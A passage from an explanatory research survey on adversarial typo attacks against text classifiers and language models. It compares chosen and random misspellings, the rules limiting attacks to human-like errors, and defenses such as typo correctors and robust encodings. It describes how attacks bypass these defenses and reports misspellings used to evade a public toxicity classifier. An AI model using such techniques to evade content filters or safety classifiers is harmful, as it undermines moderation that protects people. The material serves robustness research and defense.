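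### Why similarity scores are doubtful judges

Most attack designers use a different automatic score, the one used in TextBugger, which comes from a separate model called a sentence encoder. Zhu and colleagues kept TextBugger's minimum of 0.8. But a misspelling can cause errors in the encoder just as it does in the model under attack, so a low score may mean that the encoder failed to recognize a word that any reader would understand.

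The scores that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report for attacks on a BERT news classifier give reason for suspicion.

| Attack | What it changes | Average edit distance | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words | 15.07 | 0.97 |
| Charmer | Characters | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Characters | 6.25 | 0.86 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| TextGrad | Words | 55.38 | 0.77 |

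BAE has the highest similarity score, but a word that BERT suggests because it fits the sentence can easily change the meaning, as "good" and "bad" fit most film reviews equally well. DeepWordBug's misspellings score about the same as TextGrad's word replacements, although TextGrad's designers reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning. Nobody appears to have asked readers about these particular texts, so DeepWordBug's low score may be partly justified, especially since nearly twelve edits is a lot for a short news report.

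The encoder can also give a high score to a text that people reject. In one of Zhu and colleagues' altered instructions, the model had to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing between them. The evaluators called it unacceptable, although the word-replacement attacks in that benchmark kept only instructions that scored at least 0.8. A text with a changed digit or a missing "not" may also score high, because almost everything else in it stays the same.

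### Hard cases

When a misspelling forms another real word, the context determines whether the meaning changes. Dropping the first s from "ships" gives "hips". Readers will restore the missing letter in "Three hips left the harbor", but they have no reason to in "The company makes parts for hips". Keller and colleagues' list, built from natural typos, includes "A wan his driving as car", whose meaning is still fairly clear even though all three errors are real words.

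Readers have much more trouble correcting a mistyped number than a mistyped word, because almost any string of digits is a valid number. If 12 pens cost $3 each, the total is $36. If a typo changes the price to $8, the correct total becomes $96. A model that answers $96 will still be marked wrong if the answer key lists $36.

Typos can easily obscure a negation because it often depends on only a few letters. Changing one letter turns "not" into "now", though a reader who sees "nto" will probably still read "not". Other words in the sentence sometimes make the negation clear. In an example from Keller and colleagues, the attack badly damaged "don't", but the sentence began with "No", so a reader could still tell that the answer was negative.

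A misspelling that is not a word can be just as ambiguous. "Loral", HotFlip's version of "local", is also one edit from "moral", "loyal", "coral" and "floral". "The loral police station" is clear enough, but "a loral decision" could be local, moral or loyal. If a model reads it as "moral", a person might too.

HotFlip bans edits that produce words in the model's vocabulary, which would stop "not" from becoming "now". But the ban would not prevent "loral", and it can miss real words that the model has never seen. It would also allow most changes to numbers, since a vocabulary contains only some of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues list "hips" among their examples of altered words but don't explain whether the ban applied there or the word was missing from the vocabulary.

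Readers cannot recover the original form of some strings once they have been altered. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that TextBugger altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a collection of Twitter posts. A reader may still recognize an altered address as an address, but it no longer leads to the right page. The simplest remedy is to forbid edits to such strings. Hu and colleagues did this for digits, but some of their edits still changed the right answer.

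## How much more damage do chosen typos do than random ones?

In the cleanest comparison, four chosen typos per question lowered language models' accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, while random typos from the same list of keyboard errors lowered it by less than three. Part of this gap would exist even if every typo on the list were equally human-like, because random typos show the average effect of the possible edits, while an attack searches for the most damaging one.

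### The average and the worst

Suppose a sentence has 2,000 possible single edits, and 10 of them turn the model's right answer into a wrong one. A random typo then makes the model fail 0.5% of the time, while a search that tries every edit always finds a failure. Even an attacker who picks typos at random finds a failure about 39% of the time with 100 tries (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and about 92% of the time with 500.

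One attack in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* works much like this, repeatedly trying random common typos to lower the model's stated confidence.

Pruthi and colleagues put the worst case into a formula. Each altered text scores 1 if the model still answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and

worst-case accuracy = average over all texts of the lowest score among the allowed edits.

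A single fatal edit therefore gives the whole text a score of 0. Replacing "lowest" with "average" gives the accuracy under random typos.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, draw the same distinction and note that the average suits safety certification, which often requires a probability of failure. When they tested typo variants of sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, two models kept their original answer for an average of 94.61% and 93.84% of the variants. Yet Charmer, a search with few limits on its edits, changed BERT's answer for every SST-2 sentence that BERT had classified correctly. The models and edits differ, but the two results are compatible.

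How much more damage a search does than random typos depends on how the fatal edits are spread across sentences. If 5% of the edits to every sentence are fatal, a full search breaks every sentence, while one random typo per sentence breaks about 5% of them. If instead every edit to one sentence in 20 is fatal and no edit to the other 19 is, the search and the random typos both break 5%.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found something close to both patterns in coding models. They made 18 random changes to each token of a programming request. Six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six replaced the token with a similar one. A request of 100 tokens therefore had 1,800 altered versions, close to the 2,000 in the example above. They then tested whether the models' code still worked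 and was secure.

The changes affected many test cases in Python but few in Go. Within the affected cases, only a small share of the changes made a difference in Python, compared with a large share in Go. A search for harmful edits would therefore add much more to the average damage in Python than in Go. In one Python request, replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a capital V led DeepSeek-Coder 33B to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its own folder.

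Some of the random changes also repaired broken or insecure code, although harm was more common. These repairs offset some of the failures in an average, so accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. Repairs don't offset failures in this way in an attack, because it searches only for changes that cause failures.

### Random and chosen typos from one list

Gan and colleagues made the cleanest comparison with ATA, the attack that takes its typos from a dictionary of keyboard errors. For the random typos, they used the same dictionary but picked the words and letters by chance. The table gives average accuracy on three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects).

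| Model | No typos | Random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

These are the averages that Gan and colleagues report alongside the random condition. Mistral-7B's averages include MMLU accuracies of 56.6% without typos and 48.3% with four chosen ones, but the paper's main results give 54.6% and 44.8%. With the main results, Mistral-7B's average loss would be 12.4 points instead of 11.9. The paper also prints Gemma-7B's loss as 6.3 points, although its averages differ by 8.3. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion.

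On GSM8K, one chosen typo did about as much harm as the full set of random ones, presumably also four per question. The chosen typo lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and the random typos lowered it to 39.2%. Gemma-7B scored slightly higher with random typos (40.3%) than without them (39.9%).

Chosen and random typos can differ in mix even when they come from the same dictionary. Extra spaces were the most common error that ATA kept, and nouns made up 48.9% of the edited words. In one question, "jerky" became "jer kg", with both an extra space and a wrong letter. The search can also pick an edit that changes the question, such as "Time-bound" becoming "Tie-bound" in a multiple-choice answer, which could mislead a person too.

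Typos that ATA had chosen on Mistral-7B lowered Vicuna-33B's score by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random typos. Much of the harm therefore came from edits that harm more than one model. The effect was smaller on the 2023 version of GPT-4, which lost 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on each of the other tests, averaged over one, two, four and eight edits. Gan and colleagues report no random condition for GPT-4 and used only 100 questions per test, so the size of the gap between chosen and random typos is unknown for that model. A search run on GPT-4 itself might have found more damaging typos.

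### Which word and which edit

The gap can come from four choices: which word to alter, which edit to make, whether to use characters a typist would hardly ever hit, and how many edits to make. ATA's comparison largely rules out the last two, because both conditions use the same dictionary and apparently the same number of typos. But ATA chooses both the word and the edit, so its results can't show how much each contributes.

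A variation on the earlier example shows how the two combine. Suppose the sentence has 20 words, each with 100 possible edits, and all 10 fatal edits are to the same word.

| How the program chooses | Chance that the model fails |
|---|---|
| Random word, random edit | 0.5% |
| Random word, best edit | 5% |
| Decisive word, random edit | 10% |
| Decisive word, best edit | 100% |

Choosing which word to misspell, instead of picking it at random, multiplies the failure rate by 20. Choosing which edit to make multiplies it by 10, and doing both multiplies it by 200. Because the effects multiply, the gap can't be split into a fixed percentage for each.

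The next table extends Sun and colleagues' comparison of words from one typo per film review to as many as 10. It shows BERT's accuracy, which was 92.9% without typos.

| Maximum typos per sentence | Most important words | Random words | Least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
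| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.9 points when it was in the most important word and by 6.8 points when it was in a random word. (The paper's text gives 22.6 points for the most important word, which matches another of its tables, where BERT's accuracy was 70.3%.) A typo in the least important word lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so even searching for the most damaging typo achieves little if the word is unimportant.

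The last figure for random words, 39.3%, is suspiciously low. The reviews are either positive or negative, so random guesses would be right about half the time. Typos unrelated to the model's behavior could at worst hide all the useful information, leaving accuracy near 50%. Accuracy would fall well below that only if a program selected for wrong answers.

The published algorithm does this, because it keeps the most damaging of several typos for each word. Sun and colleagues don't describe a separate procedure for random words, so "random" most likely means random words with searched typos, as in the second row of the invented example. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which is explicitly a search, also pushed accuracy far below chance. Two edits reduced a character-level classifier's accuracy on film reviews to 14.0%.

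With seven or more typos, changing random words did more damage than targeting important ones, because the program that targeted important words kept editing the same few words. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker should mix the two strategies.

The choice of word mattered less for answering questions about a passage. When Sun and colleagues put one typo into each question, the share of BERT's answers that exactly matched the expected one fell from 80.4% to 23.6% if the typo was in the most important word, 35.6% if it was in a random word and 41.8% if it was in the least important. Even a typo in the least important word eliminated almost half of the exact matches, perhaps because a short question has few words it can do without.

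Gao and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of choosing which words to alter, because their program, DeepWordBug, doesn't search for the best edit. They compared it with a program that altered words in the same way but picked them at random. With up to 30 edits, altering random words cut a character-level classifier's accuracy by an average of 11% relative to its accuracy on clean text, and altering chosen words cut it by 49%. For a word-level classifier, the losses were 6.8% with random words and 68% with chosen ones.

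The tenfold gap on the word-level classifier is hard to believe. In a typical news report, 30 random misspellings should hit most of the words that DeepWordBug would choose. Yet accuracy fell from 90.5% to only 89.3% with random targets, and to 21.3% with chosen ones. Many of the random edits may have landed on blank padding added to short texts, which would also explain why emails, the longest texts, lost the most accuracy. The result for the character-level classifier is more credible, because 30 edits change only about 4% to 5% of the characters in those texts, so random edits could easily miss the important ones.

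How much the choice of edit matters depends on how the model represents misspelled words. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, a single chosen swap, deletion, insertion or wrong key left a word-level classifier with an accuracy between 60.0% and 64.3%, and BERT with an accuracy between 46.2% and 64.1%. An attacker gains almost nothing by searching among misspellings when the model treats them all as the same unknown word, but BERT's tokenizer gives the attacker more distinct inputs to try.

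### When every word contains a typo

In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) made one edit in every word, so they didn't have to choose which words to alter. They chose the edits either at random or by using the model's gradients. They measured the damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Without edits, their program scored 37.5 for French and 31.8 for German, though those translations were produced by a slightly different method.

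| Edit in every word | French, random | French, chosen | German, random | German, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 6.98 | 4.27 | 6.87 | 4.50 |
| Insertion | 4.85 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 3.91 |
| Deletion | 5.86 | 4.99 | 5.73 | 5.63 |
| Swap | 5.20 | 4.87 | 4.74 | 4.94 |

Random edits did nearly as much damage as chosen ones, and random swaps in German did slightly more than chosen swaps. Searching for damaging typos adds little because so many typos ruin the translation anyway. The search helps most with replacements because the program can choose the new letter as well as the position, while for swaps and deletions it can choose only the position.

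The gap was much larger when the attack had a specific goal. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou mention a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation program confused two words that differ by one character and translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. A general score such as BLEU would barely differ between that error and a harmless one, so the researchers also tried to remove one particular word from the translation.

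To do this, the chosen edits changed an average of 1.5 to 1.9 characters, depending on the language, while the random edits changed 5.3 to 7.7. In one German sentence, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" turned the woman's name in the translation from "Augustine" into "Rutgers". The averages cover only successful attempts, and the random method succeeded less often, so they probably understate the advantage of choosing the edits.

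### Unusual characters and more edits

The same study gives a rough idea of how much unusual characters contribute. Randomly replacing one character in each word with a neighboring key left BLEU scores of 12.1 for French, 10.4 for German and 9.5 for Czech. Replacing it with any random character left 7.0, 6.9 and 6.1. Neither condition used information about the model, so the search can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from the translation method, which was not the same in the two tests.

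HotFlip can also use unusual characters, but so could the black-box attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with, and HotFlip still succeeded much more often. The black-box attack was itself a search, because it tried random changes and checked the classifier's response. The comparison therefore measures the advantage of gradients over trial and error, and the gap between HotFlip and truly random typos would presumably be wider.

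Accuracy falls as either kind of typo is added, but it falls faster with chosen ones. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 27.1% with four typos from ATA and to 19.2% with eight. When Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to put random typos in 70% of the words in MGSM, a multilingual version of the same mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen models fell from around 40% to around 27%. The models and languages differ, but a few chosen typos can evidently do as much harm as random ones in most of the words.

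### Training on random typos

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that, for images, errors caused by random noise and by attacks are two forms of the same phenomenon. They expect improvements against one to come with improvements against the other. If this also held for typos, training a model on random typos should give it some protection from chosen ones.

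In practice, such training gave little protection. HotFlip's success rate against the news classifier fell from 98.16% to 95.63% when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the classifier on typos from the black-box attack, and to 69.32% when they trained it on HotFlip's own typos. When Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on random typos, its accuracy rose by only three to four points against a single chosen swap, deletion or wrong key, and fell from 45.8% to 41.0% against an attack that could use all four kinds of edit.

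Training on random typos can widen the relative gap between chosen and random typos. If training removes nine of the 10 fatal edits in the original example, random typos cause failures a tenth as often, but a full search still finds the remaining fatal edit.

The translation results suggest the same. The table gives BLEU scores for French, with one edit in each word.

| Training | No edits | Random edits | Chosen edits |
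|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| With random edits | 34.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| With chosen edits | 37.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |

Training on random edits almost solved the problem of random edits but left the program vulnerable to chosen ones. The 13.6 somewhat overstates this weakness, because Ebrahimi and colleagues added the chosen edits to text that already contained random ones. Training on chosen edits protected against both kinds, and was as effective against random edits as training on random edits.

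### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested random and chosen typos from the same list on a model from 2026. Recent studies mostly test one or the other.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that random typos in 10% of the words lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 84.5% to 70.6% when the typos were wrong neighboring keys and to 56.9% when they were swaps. In the 37-word question about beef jerky, 10% would be about four typos, as many as ATA made.

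Qwen3.5-9B lost 13.9 points to wrong keys, about three times what Mistral-7B lost to random typos on the same test. Qwen3.5-9B had more right answers to lose, but the set of edits probably matters too. ATA's dictionary includes doubled letters and extra spaces, which may do little harm in random places, and has no swaps. The measured gap between random and chosen typos therefore depends on which kinds of errors the random typos include.

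Larger models seem to cope better with typos, even when the typos fall on important words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested this by inserting random letters into up to 16 of the most important tokens, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. The larger models stayed more accurate than the smaller ones but still made errors. Because each model started with every answer correct, typos could only lower its score.

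*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) reports smaller losses from random letters than those from wrong keys in the Qwen3.5-9B test. Replacing letters at random while leaving numbers unchanged lowered average accuracy by 1.8 to 5.1 points on six benchmarks. The overall relative loss was 5.9%, or 5.3% when counting only questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning, so changes in meaning explain little of the loss.

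Typos that change the right answer may explain more of the harm from chosen typos than from random ones, because a search can find the few edits that have this effect. Hu and colleagues discarded 27% of the altered texts in their attack on Jev, mainly because the right answer had changed. A comparison that keeps such texts will tend to exaggerate how many more real errors chosen typos cause.

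## How much damage remains when attacks are limited to human-like errors?

Against a model with no defense, nearly all the damage remains. With no limits on its edits, the Charmer attack changed BERT's answer for every film review that BERT had classified correctly. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues restricted Charmer with five rules meant to keep each word readable, it still succeeded on 96.65% of those reviews, and the average number of edits rose only from 1.47 to 1.86. Against a model with a defense, however, whether the attack almost always works or almost always fails can depend on these rules, so it matters where they come from.

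### Six rules and their basis

Attack designers have used six main rules to keep typos plausible. Some are based on how people type, others are based on what people can read, and a few mainly make the experiment easier to run.

| Rule | Basis | A human error it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong letter must come from a neighboring key | Typing | "dnow" for "know" |
| The first and last letters stay the same | Reading | "inspird" for "inspire" |
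| Short or very common words stay the same | Reading | "teh" for "the" |
| Each word gets at most one edit | Reading and convenience | "thses" for "these" |
| Edits use only lowercase letters | Convenience | "to day" for "today" |
| Every misspelling must occur in human text | Attestation | Any slip too rare for the collection |

Only the neighboring-key rule describes how people mistype. ATA follows it, and its typos still did far more harm than random ones from the same list. The rules about outer letters and short words are meant to keep sentences readable. Allowing only one edit per word also helps readers, and it keeps the list of possible misspellings for each word short, which some defenses need. The lowercase rule has the weakest justification. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it, like the other rules they tested, as protecting the meaning of each word, but a stray space or comma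 rarely changes that meaning.

The reading rules exclude errors that people often make. "Teh", perhaps the best-known typo in English, changes the last letter of a short, very common word. People also hit wrong keys at the start of words, as when one of Grudin's students typed "dnow", and they misplace spaces. An attack that obeys all these rules is therefore more limited than a careless typist in some ways, although it can still choose letters that a typist would rarely hit.

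The rules also assume an alphabet like that of English. Koreans type individual letters, called jamo, which the computer combines into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that realistic Korean typos happen inside these blocks, and defines five types of typo. A rule that treats each block as one character would not distinguish a syllable with one wrong keystroke from a completely different syllable.

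### One or two edits, with and without a typo corrector

Pruthi and colleagues applied the first four rules but allowed any letter to be inserted. One adversarially chosen edit per film review reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%. They then placed a typo corrector in front of BERT and ran the attack again. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Allowed edits | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits | With corrector, one edit | With corrector, two edits |
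|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 64.1% | 47.4% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Deletions | 59.2% | 39.9% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Neighboring keys | 54.3% | 34.9% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Insertions | 46.2% | 26.4% | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| All four | 45.8% | 24.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Without the corrector, insertions alone did almost as much damage as all four kinds of edit together. They are also the only kind that no typing rule restricts, so the 45.8% figure depends heavily on letters that a typist would be unlikely to add. Hitting a neighboring key is a more human error, and a single one still cut BERT's accuracy to 54.3%. A typing rule reduces the damage somewhat, but most of it remains.

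The edits rarely changed the correct label. In a small human check, 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

The corrector reads each word as a first letter, a last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. It also looks at the surrounding words, then guesses which word the writer meant. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same outer letters and the same inner collection, so the corrector cannot tell them apart. That is why swaps had no effect at all: accuracy was 88.3% with or without them. (The corrector itself cost two points on clean text, because it sometimes replaced words that were already correct.)

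The corrector's vocabulary is only 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried several ways of handling words outside it. Passing them to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary gave the most accurate corrections, with 6.9% of words wrong. Replacing every unrecognized word with "a" got 10.6% wrong but protected BERT better. BERT's accuracy after one edit was 75.0% with this method and 73.0% with the second corrector.

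The less accurate method worked better because it gave the attacker fewer options. Pruthi and colleagues measured this by making every allowed edit to a word and counting how many different inputs reached the classifier:

sensitivity = number of different inputs after correction ÷ number of edits tried.

For a classifier such as BERT, sensitivity was 11.3% when unrecognized words were replaced with "a", 14.7% with the second corrector and 30.3% when unrecognized words were left unchanged. An attack succeeds if the search finds just one damaging input, so a defense that turns most typos into the same harmless word can work better than one that usually finds the right word but sometimes produces an unusual one.

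### A defense that covers every allowed typo

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) considered a much less restricted attacker, who could make one edit in every word, including short ones, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. A swap counted as one edit. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million possible versions, such as "thae mvie wis misreable". An average film review has about 10⁹⁷, compared with five million if the attacker can edit only two words.

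No program can run BERT on that many texts. Jones and colleagues avoided the need to by grouping words that typos can make indistinguishable and giving each group a code, which the classifier receives in place of the spelling. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut" with one allowed edit. If the two words share a code, "aut" can have that code too, and the classifier receives the same input whichever word the writer meant.

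Grouping every pair of words that share a typo would make the codes very stable, but a chain of other words would put "at" in the same group as "about", and the classifier could no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues therefore used smaller groups and accepted that a few typos would move a word to the wrong group. If a typo could come from words in two groups, it gets the code of the more common word. A string that is not an allowed typo of any known word gets a general "unknown" code.

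With this method, all the allowed versions of a text produce very few different inputs, and for 66% of film reviews they produce just one. A program can therefore test every input and calculate the exact worst-case accuracy, whereas a search can only estimate it. The table gives averages over six language tasks.

| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
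| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% figure is exact. The other two figures under attack come from a search that tried only a few misspellings of each word, so the true worst case for those systems is probably lower.

Robust encodings lower accuracy on clean text by 10.1 percentage points compared with plain BERT. If some inputs are clean and the rest come from an attack like this one, robust encodings give higher overall accuracy only when at least 13% or 14% of the inputs are attacks. The loss on clean text is large for a service that mostly receives ordinary messages, although average accuracy doesn't reflect how much worse some errors are than others.

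### Removing one rule at a time

Both defenses depend on the attacker following the rules. The typo corrector assumes that a word's first and last letters are correct, and the robust encodings recognize a misspelling only if those letters are unchanged. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker breaks a rule. They trained their own versions of both defenses and attacked them with Charmer, allowing up to ten edits per film review. They used five rules, which were those in the first table except the ones about neighboring keys and attestation, and their short-word rule covered only words of fewer than four letters.

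| Rules the attack follows | Success against typo corrector | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except the one on short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except one edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the one on last letters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the one on first letters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except lowercase letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
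| None | 100% | 100% |

The 0.96% is consistent with the guarantee that Jones and colleagues calculated. Their system classified 83.1% of film reviews correctly without typos and at least 80.7% with any allowed combination of typos, so an attack that followed their rules could succeed on at most about 3% of the reviews that the system had classified correctly. The guarantee holds only for the typos that its designers chose to include. An attacker who can also change first letters succeeds against the same defense almost nine times out of ten.

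The typo corrector did worse than its designers' results suggest, even against Charmer under all five rules. Charmer's 70.34% success rate leaves an accuracy of about 26%, whereas Pruthi and colleagues measured 68.0% accuracy after two edits. The two groups trained their models separately, and Charmer could make more edits and replace a letter with any other, not just one on a neighboring key. But Charmer's successful attacks used only about two edits on average, so the higher edit limit is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

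Dropping the lowercase rule lets Charmer use any character that appears in the reviews, including spaces and punctuation marks. A stray space is a common slip, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the defenses handled it especially poorly. Correctors turned "ch rming" into "cold running" and "asto nding" into "also nothing" because they treat the two halves as separate words. A dollar sign or a bracket in the middle of a word is much less natural, and Charmer often inserted such characters when it attacked undefended models. The 98.09% figure includes both kinds of edit, so we don't know what share spaces alone would achieve.

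The result for first letters is easier to interpret because all the edits still use ordinary letters. Charmer could put any letter there, though, and a neighboring-key rule would exclude most of them. That restriction may not matter much for the robust encodings. If someone hits a key next to c and types "xharming" or "vharming" for "charming", the first letter no longer matches and the string gets the code for "unknown". So would "qharming", a much less likely slip, so an attacker would lose little by choosing the natural error. Leaving out the first letter would do more damage, since "harming" is a real word with nearly the opposite meaning, but Grudin's professional typists rarely made that error.

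Success rates of 0.96% and 88.93% can therefore both be correct for the same defense. The first applies if "natural" means that readers can easily recognize the word, and the second is closer to the truth if it means that people make such errors. A comparison of two defenses is fair only if the attackers followed the same rules, because a difference in rules can matter more than the difference between the defenses.

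Training a model on chosen typos avoids some of this difficulty, since the designer doesn't have to specify which letters a typist would leave alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer, without any of the five rules, to choose single edits and trained BERT on them. Charmer's success rate with one edit then fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. Pruthi and colleagues got a much weaker result from a similar experiment, in which training on successful attacks raised BERT's accuracy after one edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%. This may be because they added chosen typos to a model that had already learned its task, whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues used them throughout training.

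All of these tests used BERT, a model from 2018. No published study appears to have repeated the rule-by-rule comparison on a recent chat model, which may be able to use context to recover "charming" from "xharming" without a separate defense.

### Using only misspellings that people have written

Attacks like ANTHRO use only misspellings that people have actually written, so they don't have to guess which letters people change. Le and colleagues used ANTHRO and other attacks to try to make BERT and RoBERTa classify abusive comments as harmless. They ran the attacks on the original models and again after adding three layers of text clean-up, which removed accents, replaced lookalike characters with ordinary letters, and corrected typos with a tool called NeuSpell.

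| Attack | Average success, no clean-up | Average success, all three layers | BERT, all three layers | RoBERTa, all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 80% | 73.7% | 63% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 81% | 66.3% | 69% | 64% |
| ANTHRO with TextBugger's edits | 91% | 86.7% | 83% | 91% |
| VIPER | 54% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 51% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Clean-up stopped most attacks by VIPER and DeepWordBug, which in this test relied on accents and lookalike characters, but it did much less against the two attacks that use ordinary letters. Limiting an attack to attested misspellings therefore leaves most of its effect. With all three layers in place, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time under this limit, compared with 86.7% when it could also use TextBugger's edits.

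ANTHRO's lead over TextBugger comes entirely from its results on RoBERTa, which distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. TextBugger did slightly better on BERT, because the version tested ignored capitals. ANTHRO was the only one of the original four attacks to change capitalization, as in "democRATs", which people do on purpose. These results are good evidence that deliberate respellings can mislead a classifier, but weaker evidence about accidental typos, since ANTHRO leaves out many of them.

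As a defense, Le and colleagues also built a classifier that uses the sound of each word and ignores its spelling. Like the robust encodings, it worked only when the attack kept to the expected misspellings. ANTHRO, whose misspellings keep the sound, succeeded on only 14% of toxic comments and 15% of bullying comments. When the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, which often change the sound, it succeeded on 86% and 92%. Training BERT on misspellings from a separate collection of news comments gave less protection against ANTHRO alone, which succeeded about 35% of the time, but more against the combined attack, which succeeded on 72% of toxic comments and 67% of bullying comments.

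### Random and chosen misspellings on a public service

Le and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a free service that publishers and researchers use to score comments for toxicity. They took 200 toxic comments and replaced some words with misspellings that people had written.

| Misspellings in the comments | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| A quarter of the text, at random | 0.90 |
| Half of the text, at random | 0.82 |
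| Chosen by a search that also used TextBugger's edits | 0.12 |

Precision usually means the share of flagged comments that are toxic. In a sample with only toxic comments, that share would always be 1, so these figures presumably show the share of toxic comments the service still recognized. If so, random misspellings in half the text hid about one in seven of the comments it had recognized before, and the search hid about seven in eight.

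Most of that gap probably comes from the search, but some may come from TextBugger's edits, which the search could use and the random condition could not. A fairer test would give both the same list of edits, as Gan and colleagues did with keyboard errors. Even the random condition is far from ordinary typing. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers left errors in roughly 7% of their words, and a comment with half its words misspelled is more likely to come from someone who respells words on purpose.

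Nobody can now check these figures against the same version of the service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which runs the service, retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. The 2022 results may be a poor guide to how the service handles misspellings today. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

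### Plausible typos, implausible texts

All six rules apply to one misspelling at a time, so a text can pass all of them and still be one that a typist would be very unlikely to produce. Each word in "thae mvie wis misreable" is a believable slip, but if people misspell 7% of their words and the errors are independent, they would misspell all four only about once in 40,000 tries.

This objection is strong against experiments that put a typo in every word, but weaker when the attack needs only one or two. At the same error rate, about 41% of 20-word sentences contain at least two misspelled words, and about 5% contain at least four. Some people type much less carefully than others, so messages with several typos are probably more common than this calculation suggests. Charmer needed an average of 1.86 edits against undefended BERT when it followed all five rules, and few readers would find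 that many odd.

On each of the six tasks Jones and colleagues used, an attack limited to misspelling four words did as much damage to their system as one that could misspell every word. Those four misspellings could still be an unlikely combination, since the attack chose them for their effect on the model.

Any particular combination of typos is unlikely, even one that a person has just typed, so the low probability of a single altered text is poor evidence that an attack is unrealistic. The risk to ordinary users depends on the combined probability of all the typos that would make the model fail. Tests with realistic random typos estimate this probability directly. Limiting attacks to human-like errors can show that a person could have typed a damaging text, but not how often this will happen.

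Some researchers have tried to judge the whole text by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for a language model to predict. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show why this works badly for typos. GPT-2, a 2019 model, gave "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" one of 237, but "This film is goodd" scored 1,045. A limit on perplexity would allow the edit that reverses the meaning and reject the harmless typo. It would also reject many natural typing errors, because they raise perplexity just as much.

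A better limit would use statistics on human typing errors to estimate the probability of the whole altered text, and allow only texts above some minimum. It would probably exclude "thae mvie wis misreable" but allow "inspird", and an attacker could still put that single error in the word that matters most.

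## How large is the risk in real use?

Accidental typos typically lower a model's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to several percentage points, depending on the task, the language and whether a typo falls on a number. The risk from people who want a model to fail has to be measured separately, because their success depends on what they can see, how often they can try and what their text has to achieve.

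### Accidents and attacks

Someone who types "terribke" in a film review by mistake doesn't know which misspellings the model handles badly, so whether the model fails depends on typing habits and chance. Someone who writes "fr3e m0ney" to get past a spam filter can see whether the message gets through, try another spelling if it doesn't, and keep using the one that works.

For accidents, the right measurement is an average over the typos people make, weighted by how common each one is. For attacks, it is the success rate of a search that has the same information, number of tries and freedom to edit as a real attacker.

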